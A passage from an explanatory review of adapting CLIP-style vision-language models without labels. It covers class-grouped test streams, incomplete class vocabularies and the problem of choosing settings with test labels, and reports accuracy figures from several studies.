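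Huang, Chen and colleagues found less severe losses when they grouped images of the same class together in the stream. Most methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP, although they got worse as the grouping became stronger. When the stream presented one class at a time, StatA reached 53.5% and a newer method, MOON, reached 71.0%. Both methods estimate which classes are present and use this to adjust their predictions, much like the provably optimal correction for changed class frequencies. (Two of the study's authors also helped to develop MOON.)

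Adaptation can make CLIP perform worse when the list of class names is incomplete. A user who adapts CLIP to wildlife photographs may list only the species of interest, then want to identify others in the same archive. In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated this by withholding 30% of the class names during adaptation and restoring them for the test. Unadapted CLIP averaged 54.8% on eight datasets. Seven of nine earlier adaptation methods did worse, and the other two gained less than half a percentage point.

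GRIP, which trains on a growing set of confident pseudo-labels, averaged 49.9%. Images from the unlisted classes are given the names of listed ones, and training on these labels biases the prompt towards the listed classes. GRIP's accuracy on flowers fell from 63.6% to 53.6%, but on aerial and satellite scenes it rose from 54.5% to 59.4%, so adaptation can still help when some class names are missing.

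The problem also affects stronger models. GRIP lowered the accuracy of a version of Perception Encoder on four of five datasets, including from 55.2% to 45.0% on types of aircraft. Qin and colleagues propose grouping the unlabelled images into twice as many clusters as there are class names and also training on those clusters. This raised the original CLIP model's average accuracy to 57.7%.

### Settings chosen with test labels

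Every method that trains needs settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, changing only TPT's learning rate moved its accuracy on ImageNet-A between 47.4% and 52.7%. Unadapted CLIP scores 47.9%, so a bad choice can remove the whole benefit. If developers choose the learning rate by checking accuracy on labelled test images, the method has used labels, even if the adaptation step didn't use any.

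Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much this matters for ordinary image classifiers. They noted that most papers listed their final settings without explaining the choice. For the entropy-minimisation method Tent, they tried eight combinations of settings on damaged images from 100 classes, then compared ways of choosing among them.

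| How the settings were chosen | Tent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on all test labels | 60.2% |
| Highest accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 59.2% |
| Highest accuracy on a different labelled dataset | 59.6% |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 5.3% |
| *No adaptation* | *53.6%* |

Choosing settings by low entropy fails because a model that confidently gives every image the same label has very low entropy. The ranking of methods also depended on how the settings were chosen. EATA, which filters out unreliable images before training, came second when the settings were chosen using test labels, but Tent beat it under four of the five ways of choosing them without those labels. Only MEMO, which resets the model after every image, was robust to how the settings were chosen.

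Similar doubts apply to the CLIP studies. Sheng and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended, and describe tuning at test time as an open problem. If the developers chose those settings using labels from the same benchmarks, even a fair comparison between methods could exaggerate what a user without labels would gain.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam are more open about this. Their alternative to entropy also favours larger crops, and it raised average accuracy on 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. They used labelled images to choose its two settings, and scored each image with settings chosen on other images. The entropy baseline had fixed settings. They also call one of their measurements, which predicts which datasets will benefit, "label-free", but it compares crop sizes between correct and incorrect views, and identifying the correct views requires labels.
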